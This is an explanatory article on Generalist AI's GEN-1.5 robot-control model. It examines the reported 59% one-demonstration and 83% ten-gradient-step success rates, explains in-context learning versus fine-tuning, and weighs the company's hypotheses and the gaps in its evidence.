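# GEN-1.5's ten-task results: 59% success from one demonstration, 83% after ten gradient steps

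## What Generalist AI tested and reported in August 2026

In August 2026, the American company Generalist AI announced GEN-1.5, a model for controlling robots. The company tested a robot running GEN-1.5 on ten short manipulation tasks, including twisting the lid off a glass jar. The model first received one recorded demonstration of each task, 3 to 12 seconds long, and no training on it. The robot succeeded 59% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten gradient steps (adjustments to the model) per task, based on five minutes of recordings, or about 50 demonstrations, average success was 83%, with a standard deviation of 9 points.

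Both figures come from *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a post on Generalist's blog. A robot that fails four times in ten is too unreliable for a production line, and the company itself calls the success rates modest and the tasks simple. It says the result is new because the robot needed so little preparation for each task. Generalist says that training an earlier robot model on a new task could take tens of thousands of gradient steps, and sometimes orders of magnitude more.

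### How a robot model works

Фокин (2026) explained in *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки*, an article for the Russian science site N+1, that robots have traditionally followed fixed programs, which suit a conveyor belt but can fail when something unexpected happens. GEN-1.5 is a neural network, with no fixed program for each task. It takes in video, other sensor readings, language and the robot's joint positions, and outputs 100 motion commands per second. According to Фокин, the tests used a stationary two-armed robot working at a table.

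Suppose a closed glass jar stands on that table. The model computes the next stretch of motion from camera images of the jar and joint-sensor readings of the arms' position. If the jar slides a little, the next images show its new position and the model adjusts its commands. Engineers call this closed-loop control. A ten-second attempt at the lid involves about a thousand commands, so an early slip need not ruin the attempt. The hands can be very simple. In Mitchell's interview *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* (2026), the company's founding mechanical engineer, Samantha Castellanos, describes its gripper as having one degree of freedom. Such a gripper only opens and closes, so the arm has to do the twisting.

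The motion the model produces from given images depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on broad data, sets their values. In outline, the model predicts the next motion from a stretch of recorded activity, and the training program compares the prediction with the recorded motion. For its first model, GEN-0, Generalist measured the error as the squared distance between the two.

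A gradient step is one small change to a model's weights, made in a direction calculated to lower the error on a batch of examples. The weights w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights, and η sets the size of the change. Pretraining consists of a very large number of these steps.

To show the pretrained model how to open a jar, a person uses a pair of handheld grippers to twist the lid off a jar once while sensors record the view and the motions. This recording is a demonstration. Generalist can place it in the model's context window, the stretch of recent input that the model can use at once (30 seconds for GEN-1.5). The company calls a demonstration used this way a physical prompt. The robot then tries to open the jar in front of it. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from its context without any change to its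 weights, and it is one-shot when there is only one demonstration. Harvey (2026) concludes in *Watch Once, Learn Fast* that nothing learned this way persists after the recording leaves the window.

The alternative is fine-tuning, which means further training the pretrained model on data from the task at hand. For jar opening, Generalist runs ten gradient steps on five minutes of jar openings. This slightly changes the model's weights, so it no longer needs a demonstration in its context window. Each attempt by the robot is called a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts judged to have completed the task. Across the ten tasks, the success rate was 59% with one demonstration in the context window and 83% with fine-tuning.

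Much of this vocabulary comes from language models, and Generalist draws a parallel with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It says GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% accuracy across a broad set of language tasks with one worked example in its prompt, and up to about 65% with around a hundred. These scores can't be compared directly with GEN-1.5's 59% and 83%, because answering text questions is too different from physical tasks such as opening jars. The 83% also required training, whereas GPT-3's examples were only added to its prompt and its weights didn't change.

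### GEN-0 and GEN-1

Pete Florence, Andy Zeng and Andrew Barry founded Generalist in 2024. *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (Dotson, 2026) reported that Barry had been a roboticist at Boston Dynamics and Florence a senior scientist at DeepMind, where he helped create RT-2 and PaLM-E, two early models that connected language and vision to robot control. The $400 million round closed in June 2026. A regulatory filing cited in 智东西's *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026) shows that Generalist raised about $198 million more in August, the month it announced GEN-1.5.

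Generalist is betting mainly on its way of collecting training data. Many robotics groups use teleoperation, in which a person drives a robot remotely, so each additional operator may need another expensive robot. Generalist has people do the work with their own arms while holding or wearing cheap devices that record what they see and how they move. Mitchell traces the idea to the Universal Manipulation Interface, a research project from Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute in which people washed dishes or picked things up using puppet-like grippers fitted with cameras.

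In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, the company put its collection at 270,000 hours, which is about 31 years of activity around the clock. The main finding was a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of pretraining and the performance that follows. The team pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of data, trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks, and found that more pretraining lowered the error on all 16. The relation had the form

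L(D) = (C / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data, L is the error in predicting the next motion on a given task, and C and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Under a law like this, every doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^−α. Improvement continues, but each further cut of the same proportion takes twice as much new data as the last. Size mattered as well: models with one billion weights soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with seven billion went on improving.

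Prediction error is only a proxy for task success, since a model can match recorded motions closely and still drop the jar. Generalist therefore needed evidence from real robots as well, and it reported that more pretraining also brought higher success rates in blind comparisons. It later conceded that GEN-0 was not good enough for commercial use.

Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026, by which time the data had passed half a million hours. The company reported 99% average success on a set of simple tasks, using about one hour of robot data for each. It compared GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining at all:

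| Task | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | GEN-0 without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |
| Average | 99% | 64% | 19% |

The averages Generalist quotes are the plain means of these three rows, so the comparison is based on three tasks. The gap between 19% and 64% is fairly clean evidence for pretraining, because the model is otherwise the same. The gap between 64% and 99% has several causes. GEN-1 had more data and computing power, and Generalist also credits learning from the robot's own experience, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. The company describes GEN-1 as a system more than a single set of weights.

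Around the same time, Generalist (2026) published an essay on its methods that described a plan to give a robot a small amount of data for each task, then keep reducing that amount while raising performance. The August results indicate that GEN-1.5 advanced the first aim but not the second. Performance was 99% with an hour of data per task, 83% with five minutes, and 59% with 12 seconds or less. The tasks differed, so these three figures are not points on a single curve.

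### From hundreds of gradient steps to none

Generalist pretrained GEN-1.5 in a separate run that began in parallel with GEN-1's and had been going for more than eight months when the company announced the model. The training data were recordings of activity in homes, warehouses, factories and elsewhere, with none from simulation, and the training program sampled them in random unbroken stretches. Generalist reports that the model's error in predicting the next motion, measured on recordings held out of training, kept falling through three phases of the run. The team also changed the model's architecture and algorithms during the run, so the effect of more data is hard to separate from the effect of better methods.

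While the run continued, the team tested how few gradient steps it could use to adapt the model to a new task. At first it needed hundreds, later tens, and eventually a single step on one minute of data was enough. The team then took no steps and instead put a demonstration into the context window. The robot showed some measurable competence, which the company writes was unexpected.

This history somewhat supports Generalist's statement that it never trained the model for in-context learning, since the team discovered the ability late, while pursuing a different question. But it is weak evidence of a trend, because Generalist doesn't give success rates for the stages at which adaptation took hundreds or tens of steps, define what counted as having learned a task at each stage, or report one-shot success for earlier versions of the model. The ability existed by August 2026, but it is unclear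 whether it grew steadily with pretraining or appeared late. This matters for the company's expectation that further pretraining will make adaptation even more efficient.

### A company blog post as the only source

Generalist published these results on its own website with videos and a few charts, but without a technical paper that would let another laboratory repeat the work. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, observes that all the core figures come from the company, which has not disclosed the number of weights in GEN-1.5 or the full training recipe. Generalist also has not published the total hours of pretraining data, although it did so for both earlier models.

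Outsiders cannot test the model independently. Generalist released no weights or public interface for running GEN-1.5, and using it requires a direct partnership, according to a MarkTechPost article that gmagazine reposted. The index of Generalist's blog has the GEN-1.5 post at the top and lists no separate technical report on the model.

Press coverage adds little independent evidence. IoT Tech News (2026) names all ten tasks, but its success rates come from the company. Some robotics researchers responded with interest. Li reports that Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, called GEN-1.5 the best result so far in the long effort to have robots learn a task from one demonstration. His informed opinion of the published results carries some weight, but it is weaker evidence than a second laboratory's tests of the ten tasks would be.

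## How the robot performs a task from one demonstration

An operator starts a one-shot attempt at the jar by dragging the recording made with the handheld grippers into GEN-1.5's context window on a screen. The robot immediately starts working on the jar in front of it. Generalist also prompts GEN-1.5 with recordings of the robot's own rollouts.

The window covers 30 seconds, so a 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for live observations and a 3-second one leaves 27. New camera images and joint readings replace the oldest live ones, while the demonstration stays in place. If the attempt takes about as long as the demonstration, the whole attempt fits, so when the gripper lifts the lid away, the model can still use the images of the gripper first closing on it.

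The loop of prediction, motion and new images continues until the lid is off or someone ends the attempt. In its post, Generalist does not give a time limit or say how many of the prompts in the ten-task test came from people rather than the robot. A prompt from the robot is probably easier for the model to use, because it shows the same arms the model will control. But it is less useful, because the robot must already have performed the task to produce it.

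### The demonstration as an input

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, survey the field and give a formula that fits this procedure. Slightly simplified, it is

Aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, C; θ)

t numbers the moments at which the model makes a prediction, and Aₜ is the block of motion commands it outputs at moment t. The history hₜ contains the observations and commands from the current attempt up to that moment. For GEN-1.5, it covers at most the last 18 to 27 seconds. C is the context, in this case the demonstration, and θ is the model's weights. The policy π assigns probabilities to the possible blocks of commands, given hₜ, C and θ, and ~ means that the model samples Aₜ from those probabilities.

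After the robot executes a command aₜ, the sensors return a new observation oₜ₊₁, and

hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁), θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

The new command and observation are added to the history, and the weights stay the same. If the operator replaces the jar recording with one of a person opening a zipper, the same weights should produce different motions. Fine-tuning instead changes θ and leaves C empty.

The formula leaves open how a demonstration influences any particular command. One common mechanism, which Huang and colleagues also describe, is attention. The model splits the demonstration into elements d₁, d₂ and so on, each perhaps one image with the motion recorded at that instant. It computes a score s(hₜ, dᵢ) for how well each element matches the current situation, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

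mᵢ = exp s(hₜ, dᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(hₜ, dₖ)

The next motion then depends on a mixture of the elements in those proportions. The recorded approach would get the largest share while the gripper moves toward the jar, and the recorded twist would get it after the gripper closes on the lid. It is unknown whether GEN-1.5 works this way. The survey lists it among the policies that generate actions from demonstrations, but the entry for how it processes them is blank.

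### Replay, instructions and lasting skills

Robots could repeat a demonstrated motion long before they used neural networks. Generalist traces the idea to the 1954 patent for the Unimate, an industrial arm that a person taught by guiding it through a movement. Replaying a recorded motion works if the object, such as a jar, is exactly where it was during the recording and nothing slips.

*Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues, 2023) tested the limits of replaying a demonstration in video games. One baseline was a lookup table that searched the demonstration for the current game state and returned the expert's action there. In a fully predictable game, such a table plays as well as the expert. The researchers made their games unpredictable, so players often reached states that were not in the demonstration. A model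 that generated its own actions beat the table on four new tasks in MiniHack, a set of dungeon games.

GEN-1.5 also generates its motions instead of replaying the recorded ones. Li reports that the robot attempted each task with the objects in new positions, where an exact replay would miss them. Generalist adds that the prompted robot can recover from some mistakes. However, Generalist published no replay baseline. A program that shifted the recorded path to match an object's new position might have succeeded on some of the ten tasks, and it is unknown how close it would have come to the 59% success rate.

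A written instruction is another way to specify a task, and GEN-1.5 accepts language as an input. The roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) argues in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that language usually leaves too much open. "Put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or which way the labels should face. Generalist's example is seating two Lego bricks, which is far easier to show than to describe. But a demonstration can include details that aren't part of the task. If the person holds the jar in the left hand, the recording alone doesn't show whether the task requires the left hand. Generalist writes that the model must infer the goal from the demonstration, which implies that the robot received no written instruction in the one-shot test, though the post does not say so outright.

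When the operator removes the recording from the window, C is empty and the robot goes back to whatever it could do with the jar unprompted. That baseline is unknown because Generalist reports no unprompted control. The robot may briefly keep some of the skill, since its own successful attempt is still in the rolling history and its rollouts also work as prompts. That attempt leaves the window within 30 seconds.

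The operator can save the recording on a disk and load it again the next day, so a workshop could keep a library of short demonstrations and load the one it needs. Generalist proposes building longer jobs from such a library, and in one video the robot chained two separately recorded prompts. The library is a kind of lasting memory, but it is stored outside the model, and repeatedly loading a demonstration of opening a jar does not make the robot better at opening jars.

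### The claim that nobody trained for this

Generalist says it did not explicitly train GEN-1.5 for in-context learning, meaning that it made no architectural changes to promote this ability, added no training objectives to encourage improvisation, and used no meta-learning. Meta-learning trains a model to adapt quickly, often with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model takes a gradient step on a few examples of one task, and in the outer loop, the training program adjusts the starting weights θ so that such steps work better. Ordinary training lowers the error L(θ), whereas this form of meta-learning lowers L(θ − η∇L(θ)), the error after the model has adapted.

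Packing is a simpler way to train for in-context learning. It puts several examples of the same task next to each other in the context, so the model can use the earlier ones to lower its error on the last. Raparthy's team did this with its game-playing model. Generalist says it built no infrastructure for packing.

A physical prompt therefore differs from the training data, which consists of continuous recordings. In a prompted attempt, the images show a person's grippers lifting the lid off a jar, then jump to the robot's grippers above a different jar with its lid still on. Generalist says the model never saw such jumps in time during pretraining. The model could easily have treated the material before the jump as irrelevant, or produced nonsense.

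The claim is surprising because, according to Paxton, this behavior does not seem to arise naturally in robot models as it does in language models, and developers often have to train for it specifically. Outsiders can't confirm that GEN-1.5 is an exception without the full training recipe. Even without explicit training, a model gets practice at using earlier examples if it is pretrained on many continuous spans of repeated work. For example, when a worker opens five jars in half a minute, the first four jars help to predict the fifth.

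### Bursty and uneven data

Generalist calls the cause difficult to pinpoint and offers two hypotheses. One is that physical activity has statistical properties that researchers have linked to in-context learning in language models: burstiness and a Zipfian distribution. Something is bursty if it appears in clusters. A rare surname may be missing from thousands of pages and then turn up thirty times in one chapter. In a Zipfian distribution a few items are very common and most are rare, roughly according to

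p(x) ∝ 1 / x^z

where x is an item's rank (1 for the most common), p(x) is its frequency, and a larger z makes the distribution more uneven.

The link comes from a 2022 paper by Chan, Santoro and colleagues, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labeled characters, then a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorizing labels in its weights. In the bursty sequences, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead copy the label from the context.

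The researchers tested the models on characters they had never seen, with arbitrary labels, so a model could beat the 50% expected from guessing only by using the labels in its context. Models did better when more of their training sequences were bursty, and when the researchers raised the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. In-context learning needed both conditions. Recurrent networks, an older design, never beat guessing, even with the same training data.

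The Zipfian part of the hypothesis fits these results less well than Generalist's wording suggests. Making the distribution more uneven reduced in-context learning, but it allowed the models to memorize characters as well. With z = 0, where all characters are equally common, the models learned from context but memorized nothing. Around z = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, they memorized the common characters and still learned new ones from context. A robot model needs both abilities, because the motor skills have to be in its weights before a demonstration can direct them. So a Zipfian distribution might explain why GEN-1.5 kept its in-context learning alongside ordinary skills, but it doesn't explain well where in-context learning came from.

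Chan and colleagues also found that some models relied on the context early in training and more on their weights later. Longer pretraining therefore may not strengthen the ability to learn from context, which is a reason for caution about Generalist's expectation that this ability will keep improving.

Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond text and images. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) compared language models with models trained to predict DNA sequences. Both became better at continuing a pattern with more examples in the context. This makes it more plausible that a model trained on motion could acquire the ability too, although predicting DNA doesn't involve handling objects that can slip.

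The games are closer to robotics because a wrong action changes what happens next. Raparthy and colleagues defined burstiness for this setting as the probability that a training sequence contains at least two playthroughs of the same level. They trained one model on single playthroughs and another on sequences of several playthroughs, then gave each a single demonstration of a new game. The model trained on several playthroughs scored 0.78 on average, and the other scored −0.32. In further experiments, one-shot performance rose with burstiness, model size, the amount of data and the number of training tasks.

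The later *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) also reported that bursty sequences helped performance on Procgen, a set of simple video games, but found no in-context improvement there. Burstiness seems to help, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

### Repetition in physical work

Generalist's other hypothesis is that physical work is full of repetitive cycles, and that the model learned to detect and continue them. Li gives the example of a worker tightening one screw after another. Li also cites Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia. Fan thinks that repetition in the human data was probably important, along with the many moments when people fumble, correct themselves and carry on.

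The post compares this with the way language models extend general sequences. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include Generalist's co-founders Florence and Zeng, studied this ability. The researchers gave language models rows of numbers that traced a sine wave, and several models continued the wave almost perfectly. For a test with robot motions, a person guided a robot arm through 20 to 30 seconds of sweeping a table, and the researchers wrote the arm's positions as whole numbers, about three positions per second. A language model received the first two thirds of the numbers and predicted the rest, and larger models generally did better. In another test, the model was given two loops drawn on a whiteboard and had to produce a third.

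These models had trained on language, so they had not learned the motions from robot data. They could also recognize some patterns written in unfamiliar symbols. On a benchmark of 800 visual puzzles written out as text, the best model solved 85, and it still solved about 44 when the team replaced the digits with randomly chosen pieces of text.

But continuing a sweep is much easier than opening a second jar. The language model continued the sweeping motion from where it stopped, and it received no camera images, so it could not react if the brush caught on something. GEN-1.5 has to restart the action from the beginning, on an object in a different place, and adjust as it goes. Mirchandani and colleagues showed that a general model can extend a motion, which is only part of what the hypothesis has to explain.

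The game-playing experiments offer better support for the repetition hypothesis. GEN-1.5's continuous spans resemble the single playthroughs that failed to produce in-context learning, unless the spans contain repeated actions. If Generalist did no packing, repetition within the recordings is the obvious candidate for a substitute. This inference is tentative because the game-playing models were small and their training data was narrow.

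### How to test the hypotheses on robots

The two hypotheses overlap, since a worker who opens five jars in a row and none for the rest of the week produces data that is both repetitive and bursty. They differ on whether the model needs rare activities. If repetition is enough, a model trained on a few very repetitive jobs should learn from demonstrations. If the results from handwritten characters apply here, the model also needs training data with many different activities, most of them rare.

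Generalist could use its searchable collection of almost 1.9 million pretraining scenes to test whether the data is bursty or Zipfian. It could check whether the same action occurs twice within 30 seconds more often than expected by chance, and rank activities by frequency to estimate the Zipf exponent, z. The post includes no such measurements, so we don't yet know whether the data has either property.

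Counting would show only that the properties exist. To test whether they cause in-context learning, Generalist would have to train several copies of the model on the same number of hours, changing one property at a time. One copy could train on spans in which no action repeats, and another on repetitive spans from only a few kinds of work. If one-shot success fell sharply without repetition but not with less variety, the repetition hypothesis would gain a lot of support. Generalist ran similar comparisons for GEN-0, varying the amount of pretraining data. The test would be expensive if the ability appears only after months of pretraining, because small copies might then not show it under any condition.

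An easier experiment would need no new training. If the model treats a prompt as the previous cycle of a repetitive job, prompts that look like natural repetition should work best. To test this, the team could record one demonstration at the robot's own table just before the attempt and another of the same task in a different room, then compare the robot's success rate with each. A large gap would suggest that the model relies on the prompt resembling its training data, while a small gap would suggest a more general ability to use examples.

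### Prompts from simulation and from bare hands

Generalist has also prompted the robot with recordings made in a simulator. A scripted program, a trained software agent or a person steering a simulated robot performs the task, and the operator puts the recording into the context window. The real robot then performs the task at a table. Generalist says the behavior carried over to different hands and to new object positions and sizes.

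Engineers usually transfer skills from simulation by training a model on the task in a simulator and then running it on a real robot. According to Generalist, GEN-1.5 had no training on the task in simulation or on a real robot, and its pretraining data contained no simulated images or physics. If so, the model must be using something more general than a close visual match between the prompt and its training data, such as how the gripper moves relative to the object. Simulated demonstrations are attractive because nobody has to handle real objects to record them, though Generalist says this holds only for a subset of tasks.

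In the other kind of prompt, a person performs the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot reproduces it right afterwards. The demonstration presumably enters the window as ordinary live video, without a jump in time. But it contains no recorded gripper motions, so the model has to infer how to move a simple gripper from images of fingers. Generalist says this works "in some cases."

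The post's text doesn't give success rates for either kind of prompt, or the number of tasks or attempts. The videos show each kind working at least once, but the 59% average is not a substitute for the missing figures.

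## What ten gradient steps add, and why the two figures are not a like-for-like comparison

The training behind the 83% result used roughly 50 demonstrations per task, many more than Generalist used as prompts. The training demonstrations averaged about six seconds each, about as long as the prompt demonstrations.

### Ten steps on five minutes of recordings

For the jar, the training program draws a batch of sequences from the five minutes of jar openings, takes one gradient step to reduce the model's error in predicting the recorded motions, and draws a new batch. After ten rounds the training stops, and the robot uses the new weights for every attempt at the jar. Each round follows the same rule:

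θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ; Bₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, 9

Here θ₀ are the pretrained weights, θ₁₀ are the weights the robot uses, and L is now the average error on Bₖ, the batch for round k. The step size, or learning rate, is η.

Averaging over a batch helps separate the task from the incidental details of any one recording. If the demonstrator reached around a cup in one of the 50 recordings, that detour has little effect on the average gradient. The demonstrator grips and turns the lid in all of them, so the gradient steps mostly reinforce those movements. When the context window holds a single demonstration, the model has no other recordings there to compare it with.

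Generalist says it used settings similar to those of pretraining and did not tune them. That makes the 83% a little more credible, because the company did not pick the best of many configurations, and suggests that tuning could raise the figure. But the number of steps is also a setting, and the post gives no ten-task averages for five steps or fifty, so it is unclear whether success was still rising when training stopped.

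The post describes the five minutes of recordings for one task, brushing a block into a bowl, as human demonstrations, but it doesn't specify the source for all ten tasks. If some of GEN-1.5's five-minute sets came from the robot, they would also have taught the model about the arms it has to control, which could explain part of the improvement. When Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1, which was pretrained without robot data, the model had to adapt to the robot's body and the task at the same time.

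Generalist trained the model separately for each task, so the 83% apparently comes from ten specialized versions of GEN-1.5, whereas the 59% comes from one set of weights with ten different prompts. Harvey considers the training closer to the continual learning that the computer scientist Rich Sutton advocates, because what the model learns stays in its weights. Harvey says the bigger test is whether a robot can build on new skills without forgetting old ones. Generalist does not report whether the version trained on jars could still open a zipper, or whether one version could learn all ten tasks.

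### One step on one minute of recordings

In its most extreme test, Generalist took a single gradient step on sequences from one minute of data. The robot then succeeded 66.5% of the time on a task the company calls "held-out". The company doesn't define the term here, but presumably it kept recordings of that task out of pretraining.

This result is for one unnamed task, so it can't be plotted as a point between the ten-task averages of 59% and 83%. If the standard deviation of 10 points describes the differences between tasks, 66.5% success on one task from a single prompt would have been unremarkable. The gradient step may have added nothing over a prompt on this task, or a great deal. The step also used more than one demonstration, since IoT Tech News equates one minute of data with roughly ten demonstrations.

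If 66.5% is the share of attempts that succeeded, rounded to one decimal place, the robot must have made at least 155 attempts, because no smaller number can produce that percentage. For example, 133 successes in 200 attempts is exactly 66.5%. The score could come from fewer attempts if it averages several training runs or awards partial credit.

Generalist also reports that one-step performance improves with larger batches and higher learning rates. The team must have compared at least a few settings to learn this, which seems slightly inconsistent with its statement that it did no tuning. Generalist does not say in the post whether the 66.5% came from the default settings or from better ones.

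### Test-time training and meta-learning

Generalist suggests that "test-time training" may be a better name than "fine-tuning" for so little training. The term comes from *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), which addressed a different problem, making predictions about data unlike the training data. The method turns each test example into a training problem that needs no human label, such as working out which way up a rotated image should be. The model updates its weights on that problem before making its prediction.

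For the jar task, this would mean that the robot looks at the jar, adjusts its weights using only those images, and then starts to move. GEN-1.5 instead trains in advance on recordings that include the correct motions, and its weights stay fixed during the attempts. By the 2019 definition, this is ordinary fine-tuning that stops very early. The newer label conveys how little training is needed, but it could mislead readers into thinking the robot teaches itself during the attempt.

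Meta-learning is the established way to make a model adapt in a few steps. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, trained a model specifically for this using the two nested loops described earlier. The outer loop evaluated each adapted model on fresh examples of its task. This training takes a lot of computation because the program has to calculate how changing the starting weights affects the result of a step that itself depends on those weights, which requires a gradient of a gradient.

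Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 adapts in one to ten gradient steps without any training aimed at fast adaptation. If so, broad pretraining on physical activity produced starting weights that adapt quickly, a property Finn and colleagues had to train for deliberately.

Some researchers use "meta-learning" more loosely, in a sense that may include GEN-1.5. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes ordinary pretraining as the outer loop of meta-learning and learning from examples in the context as the inner loop. Generalist denies only using explicit loops that pressure the model to adapt from little data.

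### What a weight change below 0.15% shows

Ten gradient steps changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15% on held-out tasks, though Generalist again doesn't define "held-out." Generalist writes that this suggests fine-tuning "slightly reconfigures knowledge already present" rather than building new representations (internal ways of encoding things like jars and grips). That conclusion is plausible, but the percentage is weak evidence for it.

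The post doesn't define the percentage. The most likely measure is the length of the change relative to the length of the whole list of weights,

r = ‖θ₁₀ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖ < 0.0015

since the company uses the same kind of distance when it plots the adapted weights. This ratio depends heavily on the number and size of the steps. Ten steps of 0.015% in the same direction add up to 0.15%, whatever the model learns from them. Suppose Generalist paired the images of jar openings with motions from unzipping a pouch and trained on that for ten steps. The weights would probably change by a similarly small amount, and the robot would learn nothing useful. Without such a comparison, the low percentage mainly reflects how briefly the company trained the model.

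A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on behavior. Finn and colleagues describe their method as making the error on new tasks highly sensitive to the weights, so that small changes bring large improvements. They also describe it as building representations that suit many tasks and then need only slight adjustment, which is close to Generalist's interpretation. Both descriptions predict a small weight change, so finding a small change doesn't show whether the model merely redirected existing knowledge.

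A single percentage also doesn't show where the change happened. A ratio of 0.15% could mean that every weight moved by 0.15% of its value, or that about two typical weights in every million changed by their full value and the rest stayed the same. Gradient steps rarely concentrate the change that much, but a modest concentration in one part of the network could matter a lot and would not show up in the total.

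Generalist's plot of the adapted weights shows that they moved in a different direction for each task. This is consistent with the steps teaching the model something specific to each task. But in a network with so many weights, even random changes usually point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the plot is little evidence of how the model organizes its knowledge.

There is better evidence for the company's view. Five minutes of jar openings is very little material for learning to recognize jars, coordinate two arms and recover from slips, so most of that ability must come from pretraining. Li similarly argues that a prompt lasting a few seconds can show the model which task to do, but cannot teach it grasping and contact from scratch. Generalist also observed that the robot improvised more when the model had taken fewer gradient steps. The company presumes that lightly adapted models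 stay closer to their pretraining and can draw on a broader range of behavior. This also fits the idea that the skills came from pretraining, but the company gives no measurements of the trend.

A more direct test would freeze most of the network and let the ten steps change only its last layers. If success stayed near 83%, the existing representations would be enough for these tasks. Generalist could also repeat the ten steps on versions of the model saved early in pretraining. The weights would again change only slightly, and if success were much lower, the difference would have to come from later pretraining.

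### The 24-point gap

The average success rate is 24 percentage points higher with ten gradient steps than with one prompt, and the failure rate falls by more than half, from 41% to 17%. Both averages are statistically uncertain, and the gap does not measure how much better gradient steps are than prompting, because the trained model also had far more data. It had five minutes of data, which is 25 times as long as a 12-second demonstration and 100 times as long as a 3-second one.

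More demonstrations would probably help under any method. Fifty recordings can show the jar in many positions and the lid at different degrees of tightness, while a single one shows one position and one lid. The available results fill only two of the four cells needed to separate the method from the data:

| | One demonstration | About 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| In the context window, no training | 59% | Does not fit in 30 seconds |
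| Ten gradient steps | Not reported | 83% |

Let S stand for the average success rate with a given method and number of demonstrations. The gap then splits into two parts:

S(steps, 50) − S(prompt, 1) = [S(steps, 50) − S(steps, 1)] + [S(steps, 1) − S(prompt, 1)]

The first bracket is the effect of more data with the method held constant, and the second is the effect of the method with the data held constant. They add up to 24 points, but both depend on S(steps, 1), the success rate after ten steps on one demonstration, which Generalist has not published. If that rate were 70%, the data would account for 13 points and the method for 11. If it were 50%, the data would account for 33 points, and the change of method would have lowered success by 9.

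Generalist reports that in some cases prompting did better than one to five gradient steps on the same demonstration data. This hints that training instead of prompting could by itself lower the success rate, and that the advantage at 83% may come largely from the additional 49 or so demonstrations. The evidence is weak, because Generalist does not give the number of cases, the tasks or the margins, and it covers at most five steps, whereas the 83% result used ten. The untuned settings may also have put training at a disadvantage. A learning rate suited to months of pretraining could be too low for three steps on one recording, and the company found that a higher one helped in the one-step test.

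The two conditions also differ in the model's input. The prompted model's input contains an unfamiliar jump in time between the demonstration and the live images. The trained model presumably gets an unbroken stream of live images, and it can use the whole 30-second window for them. Some of the 24-point difference may therefore come from the awkward format of the prompt.

Generalist could get the missing result with little extra work by running ten gradient steps on the recording that served as the prompt for each task, then testing the robot from the same starting positions. It should try several learning rates, so that a poor result can't be blamed on the settings. The main risk is overfitting, in which the model learns the details of the recording along with the task. For example, a robot trained on one jar opening might reach for the place where the jar stood in the recording. Measuring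 how often this happens would also be useful.

The company could also put more demonstrations in the context window. Fifty won't fit, but two six-second demonstrations would leave 18 seconds for live observations, and four would leave six seconds. If success rose from 59% to 70% with four, more data would clearly help without any training. Running gradient steps on the same two or four recordings would then compare the methods on equal terms. Generalist chained two prompts in its video, but they showed different tasks, so they don't test whether more demonstrations of the same task help.

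Another useful test would be to prompt a model that has already taken the ten steps. If the prompt still improved success, prompting and training would be contributing different things. If it didn't, the training had probably already supplied whatever the model can get from one demonstration.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, a post from another robotics company in the same month, comes closest to such a comparison. Its model S1 averaged 66% on unfamiliar tasks with one video demonstration in its context. Skild AI also trained a separate policy, which follows written instructions, on 1 to 2,000 demonstrations of the new tasks. That policy matched S1 with about 380 demonstrations and reached 86% with 2,000. With the same method, about five times as much data raised success by 20 points, so additional data alone can produce a gap about as large as the one Generalist reported.

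The comparison between prompting and training is less controlled because Skild AI used two policies trained to take different kinds of instruction. Its tasks and scoring also differ from Generalist's, so the 380-demonstration figure does not apply to GEN-1.5. If it did, the model trained on 50 demonstrations should have done worse than the prompted one.

The original comparison is still useful to someone who wants to use the robot, because they have to choose between recording one demonstration and recording about 50, though it doesn't show why one option works better. Collecting 50 demonstrations takes longer than five minutes, since someone has to put the lid back on the jar each time, but it is still much less than the hour of data per task that GEN-1 needed.

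### Two meanings of "few-shot"

Generalist calls the ten-step procedure "few-shot learning," a long-standing use of the term. Finn and colleagues used it to mean adapting to a new task from a small number of examples, and their method did so by changing the weights. A model that takes ten gradient steps on 50 demonstrations is a few-shot learner in this sense.

The GPT-3 paper popularized a narrower meaning of "few-shot", which was giving the model a few examples of a task in its context, typically 10 to 100, without updating its weights. "One-shot" meant one example plus a description of the task in words, and "zero-shot" meant the description alone. Brown and colleagues treated fine-tuning as a separate category and left testing it on GPT-3 to future work.

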